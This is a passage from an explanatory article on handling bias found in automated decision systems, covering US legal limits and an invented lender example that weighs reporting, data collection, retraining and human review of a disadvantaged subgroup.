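In the United States, the rules depend on the state and the type of decision. Illinois goes further than New York City and has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, according to the Washington Legal Foundation. An employer there that found a large gap and only reported it would be taking a risk. The federal Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from using different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on employment tests, which rules out one of the simplest corrections.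 Regulation B, a federal lending rule, has long restricted creditors from asking about an applicant's race or sex, with exceptions that include mortgages and a lender's tests of its own compliance. Some American lenders may therefore lack the data even for an audit.

### A lender with a small biased subgroup

In this invented example, a European lender uses a network to assess 50,000 applicants a year. An audit of 10,000 past applicants finds a problem with self-employed women under 30, and a test on fresh data confirms it. The lender had given all 10,000 a small trial loan, so it knows who repaid. (Most lenders never learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid, and so can't calculate a true positive rate directly.)

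The audit includes 200 members of the subgroup, of whom 120 repaid. The network would have approved 84 of those 120, or 70%, compared with 90% of the other applicants who repaid. In a typical year, 1,000 women in this subgroup apply and 600 of them would repay. The network wrongly rejects 180 of those 600, but would reject only 60 if it approved 90% of them.

If the lender only reports the gap, the 120 extra wrong rejections a year continue. Reporting alone may still be the right first step if the lender bought the network from another company, which could investigate the cause and correct the network for all its customers. It also gives the lender time to check for faulty labels or a badly chosen cut-off score.

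Collecting more data would make a later correction safer, but it would be slow. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the approval rate from 70% to 80%, the lender would need about 290 women who repaid for each network it tests, or fewer if it tests both on the same women. To find 290, it would have to lend to about 480 applicants from the subgroup, nearly as many as apply in half a year, and then wait to see who repays.

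The lender could instead retrain now. If it used half of the 200 audited women for training, only about 60 who repaid would be left for testing. The standard error of the approval rate would be about six points, so the lender couldn't reliably tell a ten-point improvement from none. If the rate rose to 80%, there would be 60 fewer wrong rejections a year. But if accuracy for the other 49,000 applicants fell by only 0.2 points, the network would make 98 more mistakes about them. Some would be bad loans and others wrong rejections, and the lender would have to decide whether the exchange was acceptable.

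The fourth option is to send the subgroup's rejected applications to human reviewers. The network wrongly rejects 180 women who would repay. If it also rejects 320 of the 400 who wouldn't, the reviewers get 500 cases a year, or about ten a week. Suppose they approve 120 of the 180 and 32 of the 320. The approval rate for women who would repay then reaches 90%, and the lender makes 32 more bad loans.

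| Option | Wrong rejections in the subgroup per year | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Report only | 180 | The gap stays open |
| Collect data | 180 while the lender waits | Half a year of applicants, plus the repayment period |
| Retrain now | 120 if it works | Too few test cases to confirm it, and possible harm to others |
| Human review | 60 if reviewers judge well | 500 reviews and 32 bad loans |

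Human review is the best immediate choice on these figures, provided the rule for choosing cases is lawful. Reviewing only women's rejections could be sex discrimination. The lender could avoid this by reviewing every rejected self-employed applicant, although that would mean more cases. Meanwhile, it could collect data and retrain once it had data on enough people for a proper test.

Retraining would be more attractive if the subgroup were larger. If ten times as many of these women applied, the lender would have 5,000 cases a year to review. The audit data would also include 2,000 of these women, so the lender could retrain on half of them and still test on about 600 who repaid.
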